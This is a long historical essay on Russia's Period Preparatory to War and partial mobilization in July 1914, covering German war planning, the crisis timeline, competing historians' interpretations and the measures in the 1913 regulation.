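# Russia's Period Preparatory to War and Partial Mobilization in July 1914: How Ambiguous Military Preparations Were Read

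## The July crisis and what mobilization meant

In the last week of July 1914, Russia began preparing its army for war before calling up all of it. On 26 July it began the Period Preparatory to War, a secret set of readiness measures set out in a March 1913 regulation. On 29 July it ordered a partial mobilization, intended only against Austria-Hungary, in four military districts (the regions through which Russia administered and mobilized its army). Germany, Austria-Hungary's ally, had to judge from incomplete reports whether Russia was taking precautions or preparing to attack. On 30 July Russia ordered general mobilization, which called up the whole army against Germany and Austria-Hungary, and by 1 August Germany and Russia were at war. Historians still disagree about what the earlier measures amounted to and whether Germany's interpretation of them helped cause the war.

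### From Sarajevo to the ultimatum

The crisis began on 28 June 1914 in Sarajevo, the capital of Bosnia, when Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie. Austria-Hungary had annexed Bosnia in 1908, and Serbian nationalists wanted it for an enlarged Serbia. Princip and his fellow conspirators had trained in Belgrade, the Serbian capital. Members of the Black Hand, a secret society of Serbian officers whose leading figure headed Serbian military intelligence, had helped them smuggle their weapons into Bosnia. According to Annika Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914*, in the online encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, the Serbian government had not sanctioned the plot. Officials in Vienna had little evidence at the time that Serbia was involved, but they assumed it was.

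Some of Austria-Hungary's leaders had wanted a war with Serbia for years, but they first had to know what Germany would do. On 5 July an Austrian envoy, Count Hoyos, took the question to Berlin. Kaiser Wilhelm II answered that Austria-Hungary could rely on Germany's full support even if the result was a war with Russia, a promise that historians call the "blank cheque". Behind the promise lay fear of Russia, which was enlarging its army and its railways. German generals told their government that they could beat Russia now but might not be able to in a few years.

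On 7 July the ministers in Vienna agreed to send Serbia demands so severe that it would almost certainly refuse them. They held the note back until the French president, Raymond Poincaré, had ended a state visit to St Petersburg, so that the French and Russian leaders could not agree on a response in person. At 6 p.m. on 23 July the Austro-Hungarian minister in Belgrade delivered the note and gave Serbia 48 hours to reply. The demands included suppressing hostile publications, dismissing officers who had spread propaganda against Austria-Hungary, and accepting Austro-Hungarian help in putting down subversive movements in Serbia. Serbia agreed to almost everything. The minister left Belgrade anyway, as his instructions required, and on 28 July Austria-Hungary declared war.

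Russia, whose rulers saw themselves as protectors of the Slav peoples, backed Serbia, and France backed Russia. Under the military convention that France and Russia concluded in 1892, described in *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (Sergeev, 2014), France promised to help if Germany attacked Russia, or if Austria-Hungary did so with German support, and Russia promised to help if Germany attacked France. If Germany and its allies mobilized, both would rapidly concentrate their own forces, with France committing at least 1.3 million men and Russia 700,000 to 800,000. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg argues that Russia's protection of Serbia, with French support, challenged a vital interest of Austria-Hungary and therefore of Germany. Italy, though allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary, stayed neutral. Britain leaned towards France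 and Russia, but its cabinet was divided, and until the last days of the crisis no one in Berlin or Paris could be sure what it would do.

### Who made the decisions

In St Petersburg, no mobilization could begin without the consent of Emperor Nicholas II. Sergei Sazonov was his foreign minister and Vladimir Sukhomlinov his minister of war. Nikolai Yanushkevich was chief of the General Staff, Yuri Danilov was its quartermaster-general and a leading author of the war plans, and Sergei Dobrorolsky headed its mobilization section. Count Friedrich Pourtalès was the German ambassador.

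In Berlin, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg led the civilian government under the Kaiser, and Gottlieb von Jagow was secretary of state for foreign affairs. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff, had called in 1912 for war "the sooner the better". Erich von Falkenhayn was the Prussian minister of war.

### Two steps before any fighting

The armies of 1914 were far smaller in peacetime than in war. Most of the men they would need were civilians who had already done their military service. To mobilize, a government brought its regiments up to war strength by calling up these reservists, requisitioning horses and issuing stores. Reservists travelled to a depot or muster station, collected uniforms and rifles, and joined their units. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera notes in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984) that this system allowed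 an army to multiply its strength in about two weeks, and he counts it among the reasons governments saw an advantage in moving first.

Next came concentration, in which the army moved the mobilized units by train to assembly areas near the frontier, where corps and armies formed up for the campaign. The two steps overlapped, since units that were ready early could leave early, and throughout both, cover troops at the frontier had to protect the rest from a sudden raid. *The lamps are going out all over Europe*, a popular account on HuffPost, describes the French reservist's experience as two railway journeys, first to the muster station and then to the place of deployment. An enemy could see from the first journey that an army was filling its ranks, and from the second where it meant to fight.

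General staffs measured all this in days. The Russian General Staff estimated in 1911 that it needed 16 to 18 days, and in 1913 that it needed 13 to 15. It estimated 12 days for Germany and 16 for Austria-Hungary. Sergeev takes these figures from the Russian military archives and lists them alongside the 40 days that troops from the Caucasus and Turkestan needed to reach the front. The counts therefore probably cover the time until troops were ready in the field, including some of the concentration as well as the call-up. They are also planning figures that no one had tested on a whole army.

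On paper, then, Russia was only one to three days slower than Germany in 1913 and at least as fast as Austria-Hungary. These averages don't show how far some troops had to travel. Russian reservists and units were scattered over an empire that stretched to the Pacific, and by 1914 only seven main railway lines ran to the western border. Sukhomlinov's reforms had moved 128 infantry battalions from the frontier regions into the interior, where they were safer from a German attack but further from the front. According to HuffPost, muster stations could be as much as 200 miles behind the front. Russia would therefore have a sizeable army in the field after two weeks and a much larger one some weeks later, as the distant corps arrived. Germany would be strongest relative to its enemies near the beginning. Sir Edward Goschen, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote that Germany's advantage was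 speed and Russia's was numbers.

### Why a Russian head start frightened Germany

German planners assumed that France would join any war between Germany and Russia, and they did not believe they could defeat both at once. They therefore planned to attack France first with nearly the whole army while a small force held the east, then turn on Russia after a victory in the west. France was the obvious first target because its armies lay within reach, whereas an offensive into Russia, Moltke wrote before the war, would be "an interminable affair". The plan is usually named after Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen. An article from the University of Liège traces the name to the belief that Moltke had adopted Schlieffen's memorandum almost unchanged, so that "Schlieffen Plan" came to mean the German attack of 1914.

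The German plan depended on slow Russian mobilization. In 1906 German intelligence estimated that Russia would need 30 days to mobilize, which would let German forces advance far into France before the eastern frontier was in serious danger. If the Russian staff's own 1913 estimate was sound, that time had fallen by about half. One German observer reported during the crisis that the General Staff expected to beat France within four weeks. On these figures, allowing 12 days for German mobilization before those four weeks, France would be beaten around day 40. A Russian army would be ready around day 13 to 15, so the small German force in the east would face it alone for 25 to 27 days. If Russia started five days before Germany, that period would grow to a month or more. On the Russian side, Danilov had argued for a strike at East Prussia because the German attack on Paris would give Russia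 a window of some 60 days.

Bethmann Hollweg told one of his ambassadors on 1 August that if Germany fell behind Russia in mobilizing, East and West Prussia, and perhaps Posen and Silesia, would lie at the Russians' mercy. Falkenhayn was less alarmed, and thought Germany could mobilize two or three days after Russia and still finish first. Van Evera goes further, arguing that the fear was mistaken because soldiers and statesmen across Europe badly overrated the power of the attacker. The fighting in East Prussia lends him some support, since 26 Russian divisions faced only 16 German ones there and still failed to win a decisive victory. But that evidence came only in the autumn, after leaders had acted on the fear in July.

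### Why German mobilization meant war

Mobilization meant different things in Russia and Germany. A Russian general mobilization would end with an army near the frontier, and the army could stay there while diplomats kept negotiating. Waiting had disadvantages, and Russia planned an early offensive that would begin before the last units had arrived. But crossing the border required a separate decision. Russian ministers insisted at the time that their mobilization did not make war unavoidable, and Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, later wrote that he had thought it a reasonable precaution.

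Germany's plan did not allow for a pause after mobilization. It required special units of the peacetime army to enter Luxembourg and Belgium as soon as the mobilization order went out, long before reservists had brought the army to full strength. Part of the reason was a general need for speed. Jagow said on 4 August that Germany had to act before Russia had time to mobilize.

The other part was Liège, a Belgian fortress city that controlled the railway junction, bridges and tunnels the German army needed for its march into France. Moltke believed that the advance through Belgium was hardly possible without the city, and that only an immediate surprise attack could take it intact. If Germany mobilized and waited, Belgium would mobilize too and prepare its defences. The General Staff kept this part of the plan so secret that Bethmann Hollweg did not know of it, and the Kaiser may not have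 known either. If Bethmann Hollweg thought of mobilization as a way to press Russia, he did not realize that it also committed the army to attacking Liège at once.

Germany also could not choose to fight Russia alone. Moltke had cancelled the standing plan for a deployment in the east in 1913. *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (1914-1918-Online, 2021) explains that from then on, a war against Russia in effect meant a war against France as well. At the end of the crisis, when a misunderstanding in London briefly raised hopes of British neutrality, the Kaiser asked whether the army could go east after all. Moltke told him that no one could improvise the deployment of millions of men. He probably overstated the difficulty, as German soldiers often did, but without a current plan for an eastern deployment, the Kaiser had little basis for disputing him.

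These arrangements made every Russian step short of mobilization matter to Berlin. If Russia got ahead in secret, Germany would lose time that its war plan could not recover, and once Germany mobilized in response, its attack in the west would follow within hours or days. Both governments had created a stage of readiness just below mobilization, which Russia called the Period Preparatory to War and Germany called the "state of imminent danger of war". The German stage came immediately before the order to mobilize.

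### The crisis from 23 July to 1 August

Mombauer's article in 1914-1918-Online describes the Russian decision of 25 July as a partial mobilization of four districts and equates it with the Period Preparatory to War. The two were separate measures, and Russia did not order the partial mobilization until four days later. Accounts differ on when German troops entered Luxembourg: Van Evera gives 1 August, Mombauer 2 August. Germany sent ultimata to both Russia and France before going to war, and France held back its full mobilization until Germany had sent them. Russian documents are dated thirteen days earlier than the dates below because Russia still used the Julian calendar.

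| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 July | At 6 p.m. Austria-Hungary delivers its ultimatum to Serbia, with a limit of 48 hours. |
| 24 July | The Russian Council of Ministers meets, advises Serbia not to resist an invasion, and decides to seek permission to mobilize if necessary. |
| 25 July | Serbia accepts most of the demands. Austria-Hungary breaks off relations. Russia decides on the Period Preparatory to War, and France begins preliminary measures of its own. |
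| 26 July | The Period Preparatory to War comes into force in the early hours. |
| 27 July | Russia warns Austria-Hungary that it will mobilize if Austro-Hungarian troops cross the Serbian frontier. |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. Russia announces a partial mobilization for the next day. |
| 29 July | Russia orders partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary. Germany warns that it will mobilize if Russia goes ahead. |
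| 30 July | At 6 p.m. Russia orders general mobilization. |
| 31 July | Late in the morning Berlin receives reliable confirmation of the Russian order. At 1 p.m. Germany declares a state of imminent danger of war. |
| 1 August | Germany orders general mobilization and is at war with Russia. |

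## Four accounts of Russia's measures and Germany's response

Historians broadly agree on the order of events in the last week of July, but disagree about what Russia was doing before it ordered general mobilization on 30 July and how Germany's leaders interpreted it. Some believe that Russia was already mobilizing in secret and that German officers saw it happening. Others believe that Russia took only limited precautions, hoping to deter Austria-Hungary and knowing its own army was not ready. The German historian Fritz Fischer and his followers thought that Germany wanted the war, or was content to have it, and that Russia's measures only gave it the opportunity. Marc Trachtenberg and others argue that Russia knew its measures might provoke Germany and took them anyway.

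This dispute dates back almost to the war itself. In a 1929 review that Jervis and colleagues quote, the American historian Bernadotte Schmitt found it "somewhat melancholy" that four fair-minded men working from the same materials could not even agree on the facts.

### Russia mobilized in secret, and Germany saw it

The argument that Russia concealed a mobilization starts with how early it acted. Its ministers took their first decisions before the ultimatum to Serbia had expired, and the Period Preparatory to War began two days before Austria-Hungary declared war. On this view, the Period was the opening stage of a real mobilization, which Russia hid behind an unfamiliar name while its diplomats reassured Germany. German officers recognized the mobilization anyway, and because their war plan depended on Russia being slow, they could not let Russia gain a head start. Russia therefore made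 the first decisive move towards a general war, and Germany had little choice but to respond.

After 1918 Germans had a strong reason to make this case. Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles made Germany accept responsibility for the losses caused by a war that it and its allies had imposed by aggression, which gave the victors a legal basis for reparations. The German foreign ministry set up a division to fight the charge. According to Stephen Schuker, an American historian of the interwar years, in the forum that Jervis and colleagues published, the division issued forty volumes of heavily edited documents, subsidized journals and paid private scholars. The General Staff also argued in print that Russia had moved first. Robert Hoeniger in 1919 and Gunther Frantz in 1924 published analyses of Russian military papers that German forces had captured during the war.

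The passage later writers quote most often from these papers, dated November 1912, recommends "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy's fears while Russia prepares. This counts against the view that the Russian army had only innocent purposes. But the paper is four months older than the regulation that created the Period Preparatory to War, and it can't show what anyone did in July 1914.

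The other favourite witness is Dobrorolsky, the General Staff's head of mobilization in 1914. In an article published in French in 1923, he wrote that after the decisions of 24 July the war "was already a decided thing" and that the telegrams that followed were only staging. Dobrorolsky knew how mobilization worked but had no part in foreign policy, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds, even though it resembles a confession. In the same article he remarked that war could have been avoided if men like Milyutin and Obruchev, Russian military leaders of an earlier generation, had still been in charge. That reads more like a complaint about his superiors than the disclosure of a plan. In 1922 he had also written an article about how Germans were interpreting his account.

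Sean McMeekin revived the case in *The Russian Origins of the First World War* (2011) and *July 1914* (2013). He ties the military measures to Russian ambitions, above all control of the Turkish Straits, the passage from the Black Sea to the Mediterranean, but also designs on Austria-Hungary. In April 1914 St Petersburg's most influential newspaper was calling for the breakup of the Habsburg Empire. A month later a leading member of the government told the French ambassador that if the old emperor in Vienna stepped down, Russia would be obliged to annex Galicia, the Austrian province on its border. Schuker objects that a newspaper's demands were not the foreign minister's policy. The objection is reasonable, and even an ambitious government may take a precaution for defensive reasons. McMeekin's case about July therefore depends less on Russia's aims than on whether the measures were in fact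 a mobilization.

### Russia took precautions and hoped to deter

Bruce Menning's *The Legacy of Agent No. 25* (2019) contradicts McMeekin on that point. The article is about what the Russian General Staff learned from a Russian spy in the Austro-Hungarian army, probably Colonel Alfred Redl. Menning argues that the Period Preparatory to War made the army readier without mobilizing it or beginning to concentrate it. Officers returned from leave, and troops guarded railway bridges and military installations. The regulation did not provide for a mass call-up of reservists, for assembling troops, or for moving large formations to the frontier.

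Menning also argues that the measures were defensive in origin. Russia adopted them after a crisis in late 1912, when Austria-Hungary quietly strengthened its forces in Galicia and Russia found that it could not respond in time. In July 1914 Russian intelligence officers thought Austria-Hungary was doing this again, on a scale that a war with Serbia alone could not explain. Nicholas II still tried to wait. He approved a general mobilization, withdrew it in favour of the partial one, and gave the final order for general mobilization on the afternoon of 30 July. By then, Menning writes, war had plainly become inevitable and signs of imminent war were coming from Germany. The claim that war was inevitable is the weakest part of his case. There is good evidence that Nicholas's advisers had come to believe it, but Trachtenberg and Copeland dispute whether they were right.

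Dominic Lieven, a historian of imperial Russia, covers the political side. Schuker relies on him, William Fuller and Ronald Bobroff to describe the ministers' meeting on 24 July. Sazonov admitted the danger but argued that if Russia backed down again, other powers would treat it as a decadent state and challenge it further. Alexander Krivoshein, the influential minister of agriculture, said that no one in Russia wanted war but that concessions could not guarantee peace. The war and navy ministers expected their forces to be inferior until 1917 or 1918 but feared being called cowards if they said so publicly. Sukhomlinov, the war minister, took a hard line in official meetings but tried privately to let Sazonov know how weak the army was. The interior minister warned that ordinary Russians cared more about revolution than about beating Germany.

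This discussion produced what Schuker calls the weakest possible resolution. Russia would advise Serbia to accept whatever did not endanger its independence and would ask Austria-Hungary for more time, but it would not abandon Serbia altogether. The next day ministers approved a partial mobilization in principle but put off carrying it out. Schuker thinks they mainly wanted to send a signal.

If Russia was so weak, it had good reason to wait, and to avoid giving its rival an occasion for war, while French money improved its army and railways. In the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, Jack Levy and William Mulligan asked why Russia did not play for time. The ministers' own reasoning suggests one answer. Russia had accepted Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia, and at the end of 1912 it had backed down over the borders of Albania. Another retreat would not buy time if it only led to another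 demand, and Sazonov reasoned that a third surrender in five years would end Russia's standing in the Balkans and might cause trouble at home.

Precaution and deterrence can conflict, because a secret measure can protect an army but cannot warn an opponent. Russia announced the partial mobilization, so it could work as a signal. The Period Preparatory to War could do so only if Germany found out about it, which Russia was trying to prevent.

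### Germany wanted the war, or accepted it

Fischer's two books, published in German in 1961 and 1969, shifted the discussion away from Russia's decisions. In the later and more radical one, *War of Illusions*, he argued that German leaders had decided on war at a meeting the Kaiser held with his military chiefs in December 1912, and had postponed it until the murders at Sarajevo gave them their chance. They then pushed Austria-Hungary into an attack on Serbia that Russia could not tolerate. Once Russia began to prepare, Bethmann Hollweg held his generals back until Russia had ordered general mobilization, so that German workers would support what looked like a defensive war and Britain might stay out of it. Fischer concluded that Germany would have gone to war even if Russia had never mobilized. His pupil Imanuel Geiss called Russia's early mobilization a "technical blunder" because it gave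 Germany the excuse it needed.

Many senior German historians had spent their careers defending the opposite view, and they reacted furiously. In 1964 the West German government withdrew its money for Fischer's planned lecture tour of the United States, and a group of American historians had to arrange other funding. But in 1972 Geiss wrote that Germany's predominant part in causing the war was "no longer debated and no longer deniable". That was nearly true for a few decades, at least in the English-speaking countries.

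Fischer's supporters often cite the mood in Berlin on 31 July, when news of Russia's general mobilization arrived. General von Wenninger, the Bavarian military attaché, noted "beaming faces everywhere" at the war ministry. Admiral von Müller wrote in his diary that the government had managed brilliantly to make Germany look like the victim of an attack. These private notes, written at the time, show at least relief. They are less useful for judging what Bethmann Hollweg or the Kaiser had wanted three weeks earlier.

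One of Fischer's most important pieces of evidence about Russia is a quotation taken out of context. He quoted Bethmann Hollweg as telling Prussian ministers on 30 July that Russia's mobilization was not comparable with those of the western powers, and that Russia did not want war. If the chancellor believed that, he had no military reason to respond by going to war. Volker Berghahn took the quotation from Fischer, and Niall Ferguson took it from Berghahn. Trachtenberg checked the record of the meeting and found that Bethmann Hollweg was talking about the partial mobilization, since no one in Berlin yet knew of the general one. Bethmann Hollweg was also summarizing the explanation Sazonov had given the German ambassador the day before, and he went on to raise objections to it. Schuker defends Fischer on several other documents but does not discuss this one.

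Fischer later softened his position on the meeting of December 1912. In 1988 he said he had never claimed that Germany planned the war long in advance, although almost all his readers thought he had. Few historians now accept his view that Germany's rulers went to war to hold off social change at home. The simpler claim that German leaders thought it better to fight Russia in 1914 than later, and acted accordingly, has survived. The American political scientist Dale Copeland has built his own theory on this claim, and in one respect he goes further than Fischer did.

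### Russia knowingly ran a risk

Trachtenberg accepts that fear of a stronger Russia shaped German policy. He objects that Fischer's account leaves out the Russian measures before 30 July, so that the German generals seem to press for war without cause. He argues that Russian leaders must have seen that Germany might respond, because they knew that the early measures would allow a faster mobilization later and that Germany's plan relied on the slowness of their army. He takes the secrecy of the measures as proof, since Russia could have taken harmless steps openly. Armies hide many routine things from their neighbours, so the secrecy proves less than he suggests, but it is evidence against the view that the Russians never considered how Germany would react.

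Trachtenberg takes the rest of his argument from Thomas Schelling, an American Cold War strategist who described crises as competitions in taking risks. In Schelling's view, military preparations make a threat of war believable because they are dangerous, while a government that does nothing dangerous may be bluffing. Trachtenberg thinks Russia's measures affected Germany in two opposite ways. They helped persuade Bethmann Hollweg, very late, that Russia was serious and that Austria-Hungary ought to negotiate. They also gave the generals grounds to demand mobilization before Germany's position got worse. He thinks a settlement might have followed if Russia had moved more slowly and Britain had stepped in sooner. But he doubts that the Russian mobilization simply cut short a peace process that was going well, because the danger of war was why anyone had begun to negotiate seriously.

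Christopher Clark gives the early measures similar weight in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012). He calls the decisions of 24 and 25 July "fraught with risk" and says they greatly increased the likelihood of a general war. L. C. F. Turner had stressed in 1968 how much the preparations alarmed Germany, and he doubted that Russia had any military need to mobilize when it did. A historian could agree with Turner that the order made little military sense and still put most of the blame on Berlin.

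Clark and Trachtenberg differ over how well the governments understood one another. Clark argues that the war came from rapid exchanges between governments that had little trust in each other and misread each other's intentions. Trachtenberg suspects that they understood the main issues fairly well, because so much depended on getting them right. He also judges individual Russians less harshly. Clark takes at face value Sukhomlinov's talk in 1912 of starting a war soon, which Trachtenberg thinks is probably a mistake, given what the minister was saying in private. Trachtenberg also does not accept Clark's claim that Sazonov, the foreign minister, denied Austria-Hungary any right to act against Serbia, since Sazonov was using much softer language by 27 July. He admits that no one knows what Sazonov would have offered.

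### Trachtenberg, Copeland and Schuker in 2017

Copeland and Schuker both replied to Trachtenberg in the forum that Jervis and colleagues published. Copeland objects that Trachtenberg never sets out what each government wanted most. He lists five possible outcomes: the status quo, a negotiated peace, a localized war in the Balkans, a continental war fought with allies, and a continental war fought without them. He then compares his own account of how each power ranked them in June 1914 with the ranking he thinks Trachtenberg's argument implies.

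| Government | Trachtenberg's view, as Copeland states it (best to worst) | Copeland's view (best to worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Localized war, negotiated peace, status quo, continental war with allies, continental war alone | Continental war with allies, localized war, negotiated peace, status quo, continental war alone |
| France | Negotiated peace, status quo, localized war, continental war with allies, continental war alone | Status quo, negotiated peace, continental war with allies, continental war alone |

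Copeland thinks Russia's preference for peace was much the same as France's. He acknowledges that, in Trachtenberg's view, Russia might have preferred a continental war to standing by while Austria-Hungary crushed Serbia.

How much Russia's measures could matter depends on where Germany ranked continental war among the possible outcomes. If Copeland is right, Germany preferred a war alongside Austria-Hungary to anything diplomats could have arranged. In that case, Russian caution might have deprived Germany of a pretext, but Russia's preparations did not create the wish for war, and the order in which the powers mobilized matters little. If Germany would have accepted a diplomatic settlement, what it learned about Russia in the last week of July could have changed its decision. Trachtenberg would add that the ranking could shift. A government that preferred peace in June might see its rival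 arming in July, conclude that war was coming anyway, and decide to fight while it still had a chance.

Copeland compares July 1914 with the winter of 1912–13, when Russia and Austria-Hungary faced each other in a state of readiness for months. Germany restrained its ally and did not mobilize in that earlier crisis, but it urged its ally on in 1914. Copeland infers that Russian military measures did not by themselves push Germany into war, and that Germany was not ready for war in 1912. The comparison is good, but Germany had much less to react to in 1912 than in July 1914. According to Menning, Russia's main step in 1912 was to keep a class of soldiers on duty past the end of their service, which added about 10,000 men to each of four corps near the frontier. Russia had no time to match the Austro-Hungarian build-up and chose not to try.

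Copeland also asks why Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, since it did not expect to fight the Russian army for weeks and gained nothing militarily by declaring war that day. He thinks Bethmann Hollweg and Moltke wanted to stop Russia and Austria-Hungary from reaching a last-minute agreement. He quotes Moltke's outburst when the Kaiser tried to halt the advance in the west: "All we need now is for Russia to back off as well." Moltke clearly did not want peace at that moment, but he had just heard that the only deployment his army had prepared might have to stop. An outburst in those circumstances is weak evidence of what the civilian government had wanted since June.

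According to the diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann Hollweg's secretary, the chancellor told him on 8 July that if war did not come, Germany would still have the prospect of splitting its opponents. Copeland takes the word "still" to show that war was the first choice and a diplomatic victory the second. Schuker draws a milder conclusion from the same entry, that Bethmann Hollweg deliberately risked war to break up the opposing alliance and did not shrink back when war approached. Schuker's reading is close to Trachtenberg's view of German policy, and the two critics disagree more here than their common verdict on German responsibility suggests.

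They also disagree about the word "preventive". Copeland explains everything Germany did by its fear of Russia's growth. Schuker answers that a war against a vague danger at some indefinite date is not preventive, and that no intelligence showed Russia planning an attack. Robert Jervis, who introduced the forum but declined to judge between its contributors, thought German fears of a rearmed Russia did not look unreasonable. Trachtenberg finds preventive thinking on the other side too, citing French generals who said in late July that they would never have a better opportunity. Copeland replies that they said so once they believed Germany had made war unavoidable, which does not show that they preferred war to peace.

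The most direct dispute over a document concerns a letter of 18 July from Jagow to the German ambassador in London. Fischer summarized it as a call to fight Russia while Germany still could. Trachtenberg points out that Jagow argued nearly the reverse, that the war might stay confined to Serbia because Russia was not ready. Schuker points to the ending, where Jagow writes that he does not want a preventive war but that Germany must not recoil if the opportunity arises. Trachtenberg and Schuker both report the letter accurately. Jagow hoped for a local war and was prepared for a larger one, which better supports the charge that Germany accepted the risk of a general war than the charge that it was determined to have one.

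On Russia, Schuker accuses Trachtenberg of trusting Clark and McMeekin over historians who have worked in the Russian sources. He also argues that because a mobilized Russian army could wait at the frontier, the order of mobilizations mattered only because it helped Bethmann Hollweg win over Germany's Social Democrats. Trachtenberg would answer that German leaders could feel threatened by a waiting army even if they did not expect it to attack immediately.

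### The disputed facts

Much of this dispute is about motives, which documents may never settle. Some of it is about facts, starting with what Russia ordered on 25 and 26 July and what its officers did in response. Menning's case depends on the army having stayed within the regulation. If commanders called up many reservists or sent large formations towards the frontier, McMeekin's description would be closer to the truth.

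Russia may not have been able to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone. Menning says that it had no formal plan for doing so. According to Schuker, the officers who knew this failed to tell the ministers that a partial mobilization would obstruct a general one and throw the Warsaw military district into chaos. If they are right, the government was relying on a middle course that its army could not safely carry out, and the decision of 30 July may have owed as much to poor staff work as to any choice for war.

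What Germany knew, and on which day, matters to each of these accounts, though Fischer paid little attention to it. Ulrich Trumpener's 1976 study of German intelligence found that the army in Berlin had more and better information about the Russian measures than the published diplomatic documents suggested. But German officers could have been well informed about Russia's activity and still wrong about what it meant.

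The hardest question is whether the reports of Russia's measures changed Germany's decisions. If German leaders would have made the same choices on the same days without the reports, Copeland's ranking is probably right and the Russian measures explain little about the outbreak of war. If the demand for mobilization rose as the reports came in, and civilian leaders gave way because of them, Russia's early steps were among the causes of the war, whatever Russia intended.

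## What the Period Preparatory to War ordered

Historians disagree about whether the Period Preparatory to War was a secret mobilization or a precaution, but both sides are interpreting the same regulation. German troops captured copies of it during the war, and the German General Staff published them in translation in *Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg* (1919), a pamphlet meant to prove that Russia had mobilized before it admitted doing so. The pamphlet's commentary is partisan, but historians can check the translation against the Russian statute, which Soviet editors printed in the 1930s. The captured copies are extracts that the Warsaw military district, the frontier guard and the XV Army Corps made for their own use, so each covers only what its readers had to do.

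### From draft to regulation

Major General Alexander Lukomsky, who headed the General Staff's mobilization department, led the interministerial commission that drafted the regulation. According to Sergeev, the draft was ready by early May 1912 and went to the Council of Ministers after the General Staff had discussed it. The preamble stated that a period of diplomatic tension, long or short, comes before every war, and the regulation was meant to use that time to prepare. Planners estimated the cost at about 50 million rubles for a crisis on the western border, or 95 million if the Far East, the Caucasus and Turkestan were included.

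The regulation was drafted about half a year before the crisis over Galicia in late 1912, although Menning treats it as a direct result of that crisis. The Austro-Hungarian build-up may explain why Nicholas II approved the regulation in March 1913, but the General Staff had already wanted something like it. The exact day of approval is uncertain. Sergeev gives 15 March, while the captured copies give 2 March (17 February in the Julian calendar). The copies are probably right, since they date from 1913. Someone may later have mistaken 2 March for a Julian date and added thirteen days.

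The approved text defined the Period as the time of diplomatic complications before hostilities began. During this time, every authority had to prepare for the successful mobilization of the army, fleet and fortresses, and for the army's concentration on the threatened frontier. The Period was therefore meant both to guard against surprise and to complete in advance any work that might otherwise slow Russia down once it mobilized.

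Sergeev writes that before the Period could begin, the ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs had to agree that war was inevitable. An extraordinary cabinet meeting would then examine their decision and send it to the emperor for final approval. If the ministers followed this rule in July 1914, they had concluded by 25 July that war was inevitable, three days before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Dobrorolsky's remark that the war was already decided would then be much better supported.

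The captured copies contain no such condition. In them, the Council of Ministers sets the starting date according to the course of the diplomatic negotiations, and the emperor confirms it. Tying the date to the negotiations would make little sense if everyone had already agreed that they would fail. Sergeev may be describing the 1912 draft, since he takes the preamble from that file. In any case, the decision to start the Period is poor evidence that the ministers had given up on peace.

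### The measures

The regulation divided the measures into ordinary ones, which the ministries paid for from their regular budgets, and extraordinary ones, which needed special credits or which the government preferred not to take at the outset. The war and navy ministers could apply the ordinary measures to the whole empire or only to part of it, depending on the likely enemy. The Council of Ministers had to decide separately when and where to begin the extraordinary measures, and it could leave some of them out. The table gives the main items in the copies that *Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg* reproduces.

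| Subject | Ordinary measures | Extraordinary measures |
|---|---|---|
| Officers and men | Recall everyone on leave by telegraph. Stop discharges. Return detached units to their garrisons. Speed up the training of recruits. | Let military families leave the frontier at state expense. Move long-term patients to hospitals in the rear. |
| Reservists (threatened frontier only) | Call up reservists and militia for training, within the year's budget, and assign the reservists to the frontier corps. | Call up more men for training than the year's budget allows. |
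| Frontier | Move troops already in the frontier area into covering positions "under cover of manoeuvres". Keep frontier guards at their posts, equipped for the field. | Send demolition parties to the railway sections they would have to destroy. Carry out preparatory field works, without tearing down buildings. |
| Railways | Strengthen the guard on bridges and similar structures. Inspect the lines. Appoint wartime station commandants. | Put military guards on the railways. Clear rolling stock from lines near the frontier. |
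| Horses | Buy the baggage horses that units lack. Reshoe all horses and fit their harness. | Buy horses for the frontier guard's baggage trains. |
| Supplies | Issue ammunition, load shells and fill up food stocks. Clothe and arm the men. | Stock food and other reserves in the concentration area and the fortresses. |
| Ports, money and information | Start military censorship. Move gold inland from frontier banks. Refuse passports to men liable for service. | Mine the approaches to naval ports. Hold back merchant ships that the forces would need. |

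Two smaller items show how the drafters separated preparation from mobilization. District staffs were to send each unit its railway timetable for the concentration in a sealed packet that it could open only when mobilization began. Units whose maps were held at a higher headquarters were to fetch and store them, then hand them out if the mobilization order came and return them if it did not. The instruction to return the maps shows that the drafters expected a Period might end without a war.

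The rule about reservists, by contrast, allowed something closer to mobilization. It applied only in districts on the threatened frontier and needed the emperor's approval and an order from the war minister. But the reservists would join the frontier corps in a way that followed the mobilization plan as closely as possible, which would be unusual for ordinary training. The training budget also left room for large call-ups. By the German General Staff's count, Russia called up 456,000 reservists and militiamen for training in 1911 and planned to call up 890,000 in 1914. The extraordinary measures removed the budget limit altogether. Menning is correct that the regulation did not provide for a mass call-up, but his summary leaves out a clause that would have let the war minister bring some frontier units much closer to war strength under the name of training.

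### The decisions of 24 and 25 July

After the ministers' two days of discussion, Russia decided to begin the Period Preparatory to War and hold back the partial mobilization. This let the army start preparing at once, without the public call-up that a mobilization would have required.

Manfried Rauchensteiner, in *The First World War* (2014), thinks that Russia was taking the first steps towards mobilization some days before 26 July. He also reports that on 24 July, before the ultimatum expired, the Russian embassy in Berlin received instructions to close out its assets in Germany and transfer 100 million rubles held in Berlin. The instructions show how seriously St Petersburg took the danger of war with Germany from the first day. They are weaker evidence of an intention to fight, because any government that merely thought war possible would want its money out of the other side's banks,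 and could send it back later. Rauchensteiner also uses the word "mobilisation" loosely, saying that France began its own on 26 July, when it had taken only preliminary measures.

In an order that survives, General Martos, commander of the XV Corps at Warsaw, told his 8th Infantry Division on 26 July that the emperor had ordered the Period to begin that day throughout European Russia. The division was to carry out all the ordinary and extraordinary measures assigned to troop commanders and administrative offices. Corps headquarters then telephoned the division and told it to act calmly and without unnecessary announcements.

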